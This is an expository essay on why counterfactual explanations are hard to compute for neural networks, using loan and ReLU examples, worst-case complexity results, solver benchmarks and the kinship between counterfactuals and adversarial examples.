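# Why counterfactual explanations are hard to produce for deep neural networks

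## What a counterfactual explanation is, and three meanings of "black box"

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input of a computer model that would have changed its output, which answers the question "why this and not that?" Suppose a bank uses a model to screen loan applications, and the model turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000. She asks why it didn't approve her. The explanation is that the model would have approved the loan if her income had been £40,000 and everything else on the form had stayed the same. She learns nothing about how the model works inside, but she gets a reason she can check or dispute.

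Counterfactual explanations are easy to produce for a small model that a person can read. Researchers have found them much harder to produce for deep neural networks, the large trained models behind most current artificial intelligence, and above all for networks that control an agent acting over time, such as a robot. The usual reason given is that a neural network is a "black box". *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) calls the task challenging "due to the black-box nature of neural networks". It says that earlier work either kept to simple learning algorithms, hand-coded programs, decision trees and other readable models, or explained a simplified copy of the network. How well this reason explains the difficulty depends on what "black box" means and which part of the work it is supposed to obstruct.

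The demand for these explanations comes largely from people subject to automated decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) write that such a person may want to understand the decision, to contest it, and to know what to change to get a better result next time. They also held that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation contained no legally binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), the EU Court of Justice did find such a right in the regulation, in the case of a woman who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula does not satisfy the right. It added that a national court "could" find it enough to tell her how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result, which permits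 something close to a counterfactual explanation but does not require one.

### The loan, worked through

Let I be the applicant's yearly income in units of £10,000, and Y the number of years she has been employed in her present job. The model approves the loan if

0.4·I + 0.2·Y − 2 ≥ 0.

With an income of £30,000 a year and two years in the job, she is at the point (3, 2). Her score is 1.2 + 0.4 − 2 = −0.4, so she is refused. If she earned £40,000, her score would be exactly 0 and she would be approved. She would also be approved with two more years in the job at her present income, since 1.2 + 0.8 − 2 is also 0. Both statements are true, and nothing in the formula makes one of them *the* explanation. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several explanations, because any single one may involve something the person cannot change.

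A counterfactual explanation is a statement with two parts. The first gives a model's output and the corresponding input values. The second gives different values for some of those inputs and the output the model would have returned if the rest had stayed the same. Ideally, the values change as little as possible.

That definition concerns only the model, not the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a person is more trustworthy for being a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, even though it has no bearing on trustworthiness. The loan explanation is limited in the same way. Suppose the applicant takes it as advice and moves to a new job that pays £40,000. Her years in the job drop to zero, which puts her at (4, 0), and her score is −0.4 again. She would have needed £50,000. The original explanation was still correct, because it held Y constant, but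 changing jobs changed Y. Wachter and colleagues suggest computing changes in income together with changes in career for this sort of reason.

To find the changed input by computer, they look for the x′ that makes the following quantity (the "loss") as small as possible:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

- x is the original input, written as a list of numbers; for the applicant it is (3, 2).
- x′ is the changed input, the only thing the search varies.
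- f is the model, already trained and held fixed, so f(x′) is its output for the changed input.
- y′ is the output that the person asked about, here a score of 0.
- d is the distance, a measure of how much the input has changed.
- λ (lambda) is a positive number that sets the price of missing y′ against the price of changing the input.

The two terms conflict because leaving the input unchanged keeps the distance at zero but misses the target, and a change large enough to reach the target increases the distance. The procedure finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

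In the loan example, let the distance be the sum of the absolute changes in I and Y. A unit of income adds twice as much to the score as a year in the job, so the smallest change that reaches a given score is a change to income alone. While λ is below about 3.1, the best x′ is the original application, because any change would add more to the distance than it would take off the penalty for missing the target score. At λ = 10 the best x′ has an income of £36,875 and a score of −0.125. At λ = 100 the income is about £39,690 and the score −0.0125. As λ grows, the income approaches £40,000 but stays below it for any finite λ, so the bank would still refuse. Anyone using the method therefore has to aim slightly past the threshold or check the result for validity, that is, confirm that the changed input makes the model give the other output.

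The choice of distance matters at least as much. Counting £10,000 as equal to one year was arbitrary. Wachter and colleagues propose, as a first choice, dividing each change by the variable's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people in the data typically are from the median. If that is £10,000 for income and four years for job tenure, then £10,000 more counts as a change of 1 and two more years as a change of only 0.5. The nearest counterfactual is now the one about the job, though the model and the applicant have not changed.

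### Fact and foil

The form "why this and not that" has a long history outside computing. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and concluded that people explain an event relative to another event that did not happen. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, he calls the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For the applicant, refusal is the fact and approval is the foil.

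An answer that works for one foil can fail for another. Miller's example is why Elizabeth opened the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot would explain either action.

People ask in this way partly because, on Miller's evidence, they mostly ask about things that surprise them, and a surprised person already has a foil in mind, namely what she expected. Contrast also makes explanations shorter. A full explanation of why a program labelled a picture "beetle" would have to cite every feature that makes something a beetle, but six legs are enough to explain why it chose "beetle" over "spider". However, people often leave the foil unspoken, so the explainer has to guess it. A yes-or-no loan decision has only one possible foil. With a classifier that sorts pictures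 into a thousand categories, or a robot with a dozen possible movements, somebody has to supply the foil before any search can start.

Miller warns against confusing the foil with the counterfactual. The foil is a different outcome (approval), while the counterfactual concerns a different cause (an income of £40,000). *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) makes a related distinction between contrastive explanations, which set out how two outcomes differ, and counterfactual explanations, which look for a minimal change of input that leads from one outcome to the other. A doctor can explain why she chose one treatment over another without identifying the minimal change that would have led her to choose the other. The distinction is less clear when a model has only two outputs.

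The claim that people *always* ask contrastively is probably too strong. Miller himself reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject it, because someone who is merely curious about how a fact came about may have no alternative in mind. The evidence on what users of intelligent systems ask is also mixed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) and *Why?* (2021), a paper on visual explanations of agents, both cite Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) as finding that people most often ask "why" and "why not". But *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) describes studies with different results. People learning to operate an unfamiliar tool most often asked for definitions. When people assessed an agent, over 70 per cent of their questions were "what" questions, with "why" next. This seems reasonable, since a person has to know what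 a system did before she can be puzzled that it did not do something else, and counterfactual explanations serve people who are puzzled in that way.

### Trees, networks and agents

The loan model consists of three numbers, each with a plain meaning. For instance, the 0.4 is how much the score rises with each additional £10,000 of income. A decision tree is readable in a different way, as a series of tests such as "is the income at least £40,000?", where each answer leads to another test or to a decision. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) observes that explaining a tree's output means following its branches. For a refused applicant, one looks back along the path for the nearest test whose other answer leads to approval.

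A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. The input layer holds the data, the output layer gives the result, and one or more "hidden" layers sit between them. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs for known examples are close to the right answers. A network is deep when it has many hidden layers. A network with no hidden layers and no function applied to the total would be a formula like the one for the loan.

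Neural networks quickly become too large to inspect as they grow. Wachter and colleagues trained a small one to predict law students' grades from three inputs, and it already had 941 weights. Microsoft's T-NLG, a language model from 2020, had 17 billion.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation (the state) and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and training changes the policy to collect more reward in the long run. Q-learning, one of the simpler algorithms, can do this with a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, because a table covering every possible camera image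 or position of a robot's joints would be impossibly large.

We can also ask why an agent took one action and not another, such as why a self-driving car braked instead of changing lanes. The answer is more complicated than for a loan decision, because each action changes the states that follow. *A Comprehensive Guide to Explainable AI* (2024) notes that a counterfactual explanation for an agent must account for how a sequence of actions affects later states and rewards, whereas one for an ordinary classifier deals with a single input and a single output.

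### What people mean by "black box"

The literature usually gives two reasons for calling a model a black box. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) applies the term to models that are either too complicated for a human to understand or proprietary. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) finds the same division in the work of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. "Too complicated" is too coarse here, and splitting it in two gives three meanings: the model is proprietary, its parts mean nothing to a reader, or its parts are clear but there are far too many of them.

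**The weights are withheld.** A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats this as the simplest form of opacity, a choice to conceal that ordinary legal reform can undo. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* gives the example of a proprietary tool that courts use to estimate the likelihood that a defendant will reoffend, though its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex. The loan formula would be a black box in this sense if the bank kept it secret, even though any applicant could follow it once she saw it. Secrecy can also be partial, since an outsider who cannot see the weights may still be able to submit applications and see the results.

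**The weights are visible but have no readable meaning.** The engineers who build a network normally have every weight, as *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) points out, and can print out the activity of every unit for any input. But *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* calls tracing those activations largely meaningless for understanding a decision. A weight deep inside an image classifier connects two quantities that have no names, so nobody can say what it means the way they can for the 0.4 in the loan formula. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) stresses that this opacity affects experts as well as users. It need not be total, however. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, suggest that a hidden unit means "whiskers" to the extent that its activity reliably accompanies whiskers, so its meaning can be partial and imprecise. They considered mapping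 a network's internal quantities to human concepts a significant unsolved challenge.

**The function is known but too complex to reason about.** *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) separates understanding a whole model from understanding its individual components. A person can understand every component without understanding the whole. For example, every test in a decision tree with a hundred thousand branches could be in plain English, but no one could hold the whole tree in mind. ReLU networks are similar. Woods and colleagues describe how such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and how within each region every output is a linear formula of the same kind as the loan score. The whole network is hard to understand because it has so many regions. A network with n hidden units can have up to 2ⁿ, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 units. Far fewer occur in practice,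 but the count is still very high even for very small networks.

A large commercial network is usually a black box in all three senses, which is perhaps why people seldom separate them. But the remedies have little in common. Publishing the weights ends the secrecy but doesn't solve the other two problems. Identifying what hidden units represent doesn't reduce the number of regions, and using a faster computer to search more regions doesn't reveal what a unit represents.

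### Why should opacity get in the way?

Wachter and colleagues recommended counterfactual explanations because they don't require opening the black box. They argued that other methods try to convey an algorithm's internal state or logic, which is extremely hard to explain to a layperson when a modern network may involve millions of interdependent variables. A counterfactual explanation instead describes how the decision depends on facts outside the model. The loan applicant did not need the formula. A clerk who had never seen it could have found her answer by entering higher and higher incomes until the refusal changed to an approval.

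If that is right, none of the three kinds of opacity should matter much, so the diagnosis that Woods and colleagues repeat is puzzling. Part of the answer is that Wachter and colleagues promise only that the person who receives the explanation need not understand the model, and whoever computes it may still need to use the model's internals. They say the search is efficient because modern models are differentiable, meaning that one can calculate how a slight change in each input would change the output. For a network, the standard way to calculate this works backward through its weights. The clerk's method of trial and error works for two variables, but it is not obviously workable for an image with a hundred thousand pixels.

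A second difficulty would remain even with full access. In the examples of Wachter and colleagues, the inputs already have names, such as income or exam score. Browne and Swift point out that the same computation, applied to an image classifier, produces an adversarial example, which is an image the network misclassifies because of changes too slight to see. They attribute the difference to the inputs, because an applicant can understand a change in income but nobody can make sense of a change in the brightness of scattered pixels. Wachter and colleagues had already written that counterfactuals could not yet be relied on as explanations for data such as natural images.

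Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice, and that people should build models that are interpretable from the start when the stakes are high. This is a serious alternative for lending or parole, where the inputs are a short list of named facts. It is harder to see what a short, readable model would be for a robot that steers by camera.

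## Finding the smallest change that alters the output

To give a counterfactual explanation, someone must first find the changed input. This takes a little arithmetic for a small model, but in the worst case no known method can do it for a neural network in reasonable time, even with full access to the weights.

### Trees and linear models

Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a decision tree. The tree first tests whether the applicant earns at least £40,000. Applicants who do need at least one year in their job to be approved, and those who earn less need at least five. The tree therefore refuses the applicant from the earlier example, who earns £30,000 and has been in her job for two years.

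Every path through a tree ends in a leaf, which holds the decision, and an input reaches a leaf by meeting all the conditions along the path. The nearest input in any given leaf is therefore easy to find, because values that already meet the conditions stay the same and the others move just far enough to meet them. This tree has two leaves that give approval. She needs £10,000 more to reach the one for higher earners, a distance of 1 if £10,000 again counts the same as one year. She needs three more years to reach the one for long service, a distance of 3, so the nearest counterfactual is the one about income. If she had retraced her path upward from the refusal, she would have reached the five-year test first, which gives a true but more distant explanation. Finding the nearest counterfactual takes at most one distance measurement per leaf, or a thousand for a tree with a thousand leaves.

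A linear model has a single flat boundary between refusal and approval, and the smallest change is the shortest route to it. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, that route changes only the input with the largest weight, which is why the loan formula's answer involved only income. If distance is measured in a straight line, the shortest route is at right angles to the boundary and changes each input in proportion to its weight. The applicant would then need £8,000 more and 0.4 of a year more, a distance of about 0.89.

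The smallest change is almost as easy to find when the inputs are yes-or-no. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) describes a hiring model whose score starts at 1, falls by 2 if the applicant wants part-time work, and rises by 2 if she asks for less than $5,000 a month. Whether the job is on site does not affect the score. The model accepts anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant who wants part-time work and a higher salary scores −1, and changing either preference would get her hired. In general, one can find the smallest change by ranking the inputs by how far flipping each would push the score towards the foil, then flipping them from the top until the output changes.

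### A network with two hidden units

Now take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and two hidden units:

A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3)

B = ReLU(1 − 2·x₁)

The network approves an applicant if A + B is at least 0.5. For an applicant at (1, 1), the totals inside A and B are both −1. ReLU turns both into 0, so the output is 0 and the network rejects her.

The usual search follows the gradient, the list of slopes that measure how fast the output changes with each input. Here every slope is zero, because a small change to x₁ or x₂ leaves both totals negative and the output at exactly 0. In the loss that Wachter and colleagues proposed, only the distance term then has any slope, and it pulls the search back to where it began. Raising λ doesn't help, because λ multiplies a slope of zero.

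What does work is to consider each combination of units being on (a positive total) or off. Once the pattern is fixed, the network is a linear formula and the nearest point follows as before, except that the answer also has to lie where that pattern holds. With the sum of absolute changes as the distance, the four patterns come out like this:

| A | B | Output | Cheapest approval from (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
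| off | off | 0 | none, since the output never reaches 0.5 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ − 3 | 1.5, by raising x₁, x₂ or both |
| off | on | 1 − 2·x₁ | 0.75, by lowering x₁ to 0.25 |
| on | on | x₂ − x₁ − 2 | 2.5, by lowering x₁ and raising x₂ |

The nearest counterfactual is (0.25, 1). A gradient search could find it from a starting point such as (0, 1), where B is on. But a search that starts from (2, 2), where A is on, moves back towards the applicant until the output drops to 0.5 and stops about 1.5 from the applicant, twice as far as necessary. Nothing at that point indicates that a nearer counterfactual exists, because the output is constant between the two. In a network with thousands of units, it would be unusual for all of them to be off at once. A more common problem is that the gradient describes only the linear formula that holds at the current point, and the formula changes whenever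 a unit switches on or off.

The difficulty comes entirely from the switching. Without the ReLUs, the example reduces to the single formula x₂ − x₁ − 2, and there are no patterns to check. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) makes the general point that a network whose units pass their totals on unchanged computes one linear formula, however many layers it has. Questions about which inputs produce which outputs then become linear programs, a type of problem that computers solve quickly.

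How many of the 2ⁿ possible patterns occur depends strongly on the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that, for a network with d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n units in each hidden layer, the number of linear regions grows no faster than n raised to the power (ℓ − 1)·d. With two inputs and one hidden layer of a thousand units, the bound is on the order of a million regions, which a computer can go through. With sixty inputs and the same hidden layer, it is on the order of 10¹⁸⁰.

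### How hard the search is in the worst case

The number of regions doesn't prove that the search is hard, because a bad method can be slow at an easy problem. Complexity theory studies how the work must grow with the problem's size, whatever method is used. A problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The class NP contains the problems for which someone can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer. The hardest of these are called NP-complete, and a polynomial-time method for any one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP.

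Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this to counterfactuals. Given a model with yes-or-no inputs, a particular input and a number k, the problem is to decide whether flipping at most k of the input values can change the output. For decision diagrams (trees whose branches may rejoin), they gave a polynomial-time method that works upward from the leaves and records at each test the fewest flips that would lead to the other answer. For linear models, they used the ranking method described above. For networks with hidden ReLU layers, they proved the problem NP-complete.

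The proof starts from vertex cover, an NP-complete problem. Given a map of roads and junctions, the problem is to decide whether guards can be placed at k junctions so that every road has a guard on at least one end. A small network can encode this with one input per junction, set to 1 if a guard stands there, and one hidden unit per road. Each hidden unit computes ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the road's two ends, so it outputs 1 if the road has no guard and 0 otherwise. The network's output is "approve" only when every hidden unit outputs 0. Starting from no guards, the smallest change that switches the output to "approve" is to add the smallest set of guards that covers every road. An algorithm that could always find the nearest counterfactual quickly could therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

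In that network, it is easy to find a counterfactual by putting a guard at every junction, but hard to find the smallest one. It is also hard to guarantee a change within a fixed multiple of the smallest. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews what is known about such approximations and cites a 2018 theorem on ReLU networks with n neurons. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a change within a factor of roughly ln n of the smallest. For a thousand neurons, that factor is about 7.

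Their own theorem is much stronger. For ReLU networks with a single hidden layer and yes-or-no inputs, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee to bring Wachter's loss within even an exponential factor of its minimum, again unless P equals NP. To prove this, they build a network from a logical formula made of clauses such as "a is false, or b is true, or c is false". Each clause has a hidden unit that outputs 0 if the clause holds and an enormous number M if it fails, and further units penalise any input that makes a variable both true and false. The target output is 0, so an input that breaks even one clause has a loss of at least M². M is so large that, if the formula can be satisfied, any input whose loss is within an exponential factor of the minimum must satisfy every clause. An algorithm that always found such an input would therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied, which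 is an NP-complete problem.

The "exponential factor" in this result reflects the difficulty of finding any valid input at all, near or far. A bank seldom has this difficulty, because it has records of people its model has already approved, and each of them is a valid counterfactual for a refused applicant, though perhaps a remote one. The bank can start from one of these records and look for a smaller change, but finding the smallest is still NP-complete.

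In all these theorems, the method is given the whole network, including every weight. The problem would therefore stay hard even if a law forced companies to publish their weights.

### Readable models can be hard too

Finding the smallest change is also hard for some models that anyone can read, so the difficulty does not depend on having unreadable weights. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) compares how hard it is to find the smallest set of features whose change alters a decision, across models with fully accessible workings. The problem is easy for a single decision tree. It is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, for a decision list, which is an ordered series of if-then rules where the first rule that applies determines the output. It is also NP-hard for a decision set, where the rules have no order, and for an ensemble of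 trees that decides by majority vote, even if every tree is tiny, provided there are enough of them.

Finding the smallest change is hard for averages of trees for much the same reason as for networks. Artelt and colleagues extend their proof to these averages by replacing each hidden unit with a tree of three questions that checks one clause. A person can read any one of these trees at a glance, but satisfying all of them at once is hard because of how they interact.

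Finding the nearest counterfactual can be hard even for nearest-neighbour models, which many people regard as transparent because one can show the past examples behind each classification. These models find the k examples most similar to a new input and take a vote. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, found that the search for the nearest counterfactual is NP-complete when the inputs are yes-or-no. When the inputs are continuous numbers, the difficulty depends on how distance is measured, although the model is equally readable either way. The search is NP-complete for the sum of absolute changes, but takes polynomial time for straight-line distance with a fixed k. The points equally far from two examples bend under the sum of absolute changes, but form a flat surface under straight-line distance, so each region of the input space has flat sides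 and the search within it is manageable.

Readability and tractability are thus separate properties. A single short tree has both, a long decision list may have only the first, and a huge network without ReLUs would have only the second. In 2020, Barceló and colleagues proposed measuring interpretability by how hard it is to compute answers to questions of this kind, though they were careful not to call it *the* right notion. It seems a doubtful measure of what a person can follow, because decision lists score so badly on it.

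Extra requirements on the counterfactual can make it hard to find even for models where the search is otherwise easy. Artelt and colleagues report that the problem becomes NP-complete for linear models and decision diagrams if the changed input must also be classified as plausible by a ReLU network.

### What the worst case leaves open

If P differs from NP, NP-completeness means that no polynomial-time method handles every instance, but it doesn't imply that the instances people care about are hard. People don't train networks to place guards on a road map, and the networks they do train might be far easier to handle. Artelt and colleagues acknowledge this and call for more research on average cases and on answers that are good enough.

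They also point out that most of the theory, including their own theorems, assumes yes-or-no or categorical inputs, and they describe continuous inputs such as income as largely unexplored. Research on verification fills part of this gap. A verifier tries to prove that a network's output stays within permitted bounds for every input in a given set. Let the set be everything within distance r of the applicant, and let the permitted output be refusal. If the verifier finds an exception, that exception is a counterfactual. If it proves that there are none, the smallest change must be larger than r. The hardness that *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* establishes for networks with real-valued inputs is therefore directly relevant to exact counterfactual search. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) finds that exact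 verification remains hard when random noise is added to the weights, which weakens the objection that such proofs rely on unnaturally precise weights that any disturbance would spoil. Training differs from adding random noise, however, so the question about trained networks remains open.

The search can also be manageable when only a few inputs need to change. Ordyniak and colleagues note that if the inputs are yes-or-no and flipping at most k of them is enough to alter the output, one can try every combination of up to k flips. For sixty inputs and up to three flips, that is 36,050 attempts, which takes very little computation. But for a black-and-white image with a hundred thousand pixels, up to three flips allow more than 160 trillion combinations.

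Often nobody needs the smallest change. An applicant told that £41,000 would have been enough is hardly worse off than one told £40,000. Artelt and colleagues suggest looking for a counterfactual with reasonable properties instead of the "best" one, since methods that settle in a local minimum often still give useful explanations. This seems right for most purposes. It works less well when the size of the change itself matters, for example if a regulator wants to know whether one group of applicants has to change more than another to be approved.

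### Exact search in practice

People who want a guarantee usually use a solver for mixed-integer programs, in which some unknowns may be any number and others must be 0 or 1. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) is one of several works that rewrite ReLU networks in this form. The standard encoding splits each unit's total into a positive part and a negative part, and uses a 0-or-1 variable to determine which of the two may differ from zero. The positive part is the unit's output. For unit B at (1, 1), the total of −1 becomes a positive part of 0 and a negative part of 1, and the 0-or-1 variable is set so that only the negative part may differ from zero. Everything else in the network is linear.

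The solver can avoid checking all 2ⁿ settings of the switches by fixing a few of them, temporarily letting the rest take any value between 0 and 1, and calculating a lower limit on the distance of any answer consistent with the fixed ones. In the example above, once it has found the change of 0.75, it can rule out every case with A switched on as soon as it shows that those cases require a change of at least 1.5. In a larger network, one such step may rule out millions of patterns. How often this happens depends on the network, which is why the running time is hard to predict.

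Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this approach on tabular data. They trained a network on each of 21 public datasets with between 7 and 60 input features. The networks had hidden layers of 16 and 8 units and between 273 and 1,121 parameters. Even networks this small have up to 16.8 million on/off patterns. The method starts with any input that gives a different output and allows every feature to change. For each feature in turn, it uses the solver to check whether the output could still differ with that feature at its original value. If so, the method fixes the feature at that value. The result is a set of changes from which none can be dropped.

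A second pass finds which of the unchanged features must stay the same. Suppose a bank lends to anyone who has either collateral or both a permanent job and a guarantor, and it refuses an applicant who has only the job. The method can then return a statement like "you would have been approved with a guarantor, as long as you kept the permanent job, whether or not you had collateral". The solver has proved that the statement holds for every input that fits this description.

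They ran the method on 3,755 predictions on a laptop, and it finished on all of them. They also ran three well-known alternatives on the same networks. The version of DiCE they used tries random changes to the features and then trims them. Growing Spheres samples points in rings around the input until one gets a different output, then undoes as many of the changes as it can. The third was a published implementation of Wachter's method.

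| Method | Valid counterfactuals, out of 3,755 | Features changed, on average | Seconds, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues | 3,755 | 2.06 | 0.31 |
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 | 0.41 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 | 27.55 |
| Wachter's method | 3,357 | 20.12 | 4.16 |

The NP-completeness of the problem is no practical obstacle for networks of this size. The slowest case took under 28 seconds, and half took less than a tenth of a second. However, the comparison favours the exact method more than it appears to, because Wachter's method minimises the total size of the changes, not their number, and so unsurprisingly spreads small changes over many features.

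The guarantee also does not ensure that the counterfactual is the nearest one. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, distinguish the smallest possible explanation from one in which every part is needed. Suppose an applicant at the same bank has no job, guarantor or collateral, and could be approved by getting either a permanent job and a guarantor, or collateral alone. Both changes in the first option are needed, since neither is enough by itself, but the second option is shorter. Ignatiev and colleagues guarantee only that every change is needed, and in about a fifth of the cases DiCE, which offers no guarantee, changed fewer features than their method did. About a third of the changed inputs that their solver first returned also lay almost exactly on the boundary. One more call to the solver can push such an input further into the approved region, which adds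 about four milliseconds on average.

An input may have more than one nearest counterfactual. In a separate experiment on tree ensembles, Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every input that produced a different output with the fewest changed features. The search hit its five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases. Half of the remaining cases had at least 19 equally near counterfactuals, and one had 17,697.

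Solvers do well on other models for which finding explanations is hard in theory. For nearest-neighbour models, Barceló and colleagues computed explanations in under two minutes on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of examples. In one example from their 2025 paper, changing 13 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten 4 makes the model classify it as a 9, and the changed pixels match a visible difference between the two digits.

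The largest networks that exact methods have handled seem to be those in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), which introduces an algorithm called FaVeX. FaVeX found hundreds of counterfactuals for image classifiers with hundreds of thousands of neurons. On networks with tens of millions of parameters, around ten thousand times as many as in the tabular experiments, an explanation took on the order of an hour per image. But these were plain feedforward ReLU networks trained to be easy to verify, and according to the paper, extending the method to other architectures will require better verification techniques. An hour may be acceptable for a disputed medical scan, but it is too long for someone who wants to know why a robot turned left and may have another question a second later.

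### Searching with and without the weights

For larger networks, people mostly give up the guarantee and follow the gradient. *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), which pursues guarantees through mixed-integer programming, acknowledges that gradient methods produce counterfactuals for neural networks efficiently. One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every input and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary evaluations, whether there are ten inputs or a hundred thousand. *DASH* (2026), which searches along batches of directions, is also designed for speed and validity, neither of which requires finding the nearest change.

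Following the gradient normally requires access to the model's weights, so this is the one part of the search that secrecy hinders. Someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs has to estimate the gradient by changing one input value at a time and measuring how the score changes. For an image with a hundred thousand pixels, that takes about a hundred thousand queries per step. If the owner reveals only the decision and not the score, these small changes provide no information until one of them crosses the decision boundary.

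Some search methods don't use gradients. Evolutionary methods keep a collection of candidate inputs, randomly alter and recombine them, and retain those that come closest to giving the foil with a small change. Artelt and colleagues describe these as the usual choice for models without gradients, such as trees, and the most popular one for categorical inputs, where a gradient has no meaning even if the weights are public. A search can also use only the model's outputs by trying every small combination of flips, or by training a simpler copy on those outputs and searching the copy, although the result then explains the copy rather than the original model.

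The results of Ignatiev and colleagues show how well a search can work using only queries to the network. DiCE's random sampling and Growing Spheres both search this way. DiCE found a valid counterfactual every time, in less than half a second on average, with about as few changes as the method that had access to all the weights. Growing Spheres failed 63 times, but 51 of those failures came from a single dataset, about divorce, with 54 inputs. The figures for Wachter's method are not evidence for or against using gradients, because the same implementation also ran on tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient to follow.

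Keeping a lending model's weights secret does little to prevent counterfactual explanations if people can submit a thousand or so hypothetical applications. Limiting the number of queries could prevent them. The weights matter far more for images, because random changes to a hundred thousand pixels seldom push the output in any particular direction, whereas the gradient, which is computed using the weights, gives a useful direction at every step.

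## Why the smallest change is often meaningless noise

A gradient search on an image classifier usually finds a change that produces the foil, but the changed image tends to look exactly like the original. The two differ only by a faint speckle across the whole picture. It may be true that the network would have answered "cat" if those pixels had been slightly lighter or darker, but this doesn't help someone who asked why it answered "dog".

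### The same search under two names

Researchers were already producing this kind of speckle in 2014, three years before Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations, and they studied the resulting adversarial examples mainly as a security weakness. Browne and Swift write the search for an adversarial example and the search for a counterfactual explanation as one problem:

make d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to f(x′) = y′,

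where y′ is an output other than the one the network gave. The loss in the loan example is a practical way to solve this problem. The first paper on adversarial examples measured distance in a straight line, whereas Wachter and colleagues recommended a weighted sum of absolute changes, but the problem is otherwise the same. They acknowledged this themselves, calling an adversarial change "a counterfactual by a different name", and suggested borrowing the search techniques. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared popular methods from the two fields. They identified conditions under which the methods are equivalent and derived limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

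The puzzle is why one computation gives a usable reason for a refused loan and speckle for a picture.

### How invisible changes add up

Part of the answer is arithmetic, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) set out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A common input size for image networks is 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each number runs from 0 to 1 and that the model is a single linear score with weights of average size 0.01. Now change every number by 0.002, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. On average, each change raises the score by only 0.00002, but they all push in the same direction, so the total is

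0.002 × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 3.

If the model converts its score to a probability with the standard logistic formula, a rise of 3 in the score can take the foil's probability from 18 to 82 per cent. The picture looks the same because a brightness change of 0.002 is about half the smallest step that an ordinary image file records.

Raising both of the loan applicant's inputs by 0.002 would add £20 to her income and less than a day to her time in her job. Her score would rise by 0.0012, but she needs 0.4. With so few inputs, only a noticeable change can alter the decision.

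The direction of each change matters as much as the number of inputs. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel value went up or down by 0.002, the effects would mostly cancel and the score would typically move by about 0.008. This is why a network can classify images correctly despite the random grain of a cheap camera, yet fail on fainter noise that a search has chosen to mislead it. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly perturbed handwritten digits, the networks still misclassified between 86 and 91 per cent of adversarial examples.

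They also showed that the effect doesn't require a deep network. A linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Shifting every pixel by a quarter of its range, in the direction set by its weight, raised the error rate to 99 per cent, though people can still read digits altered that much. The pattern of shifts is just the signs of the model's weights, and a person would not readily see any connection between it and 3s or 7s.

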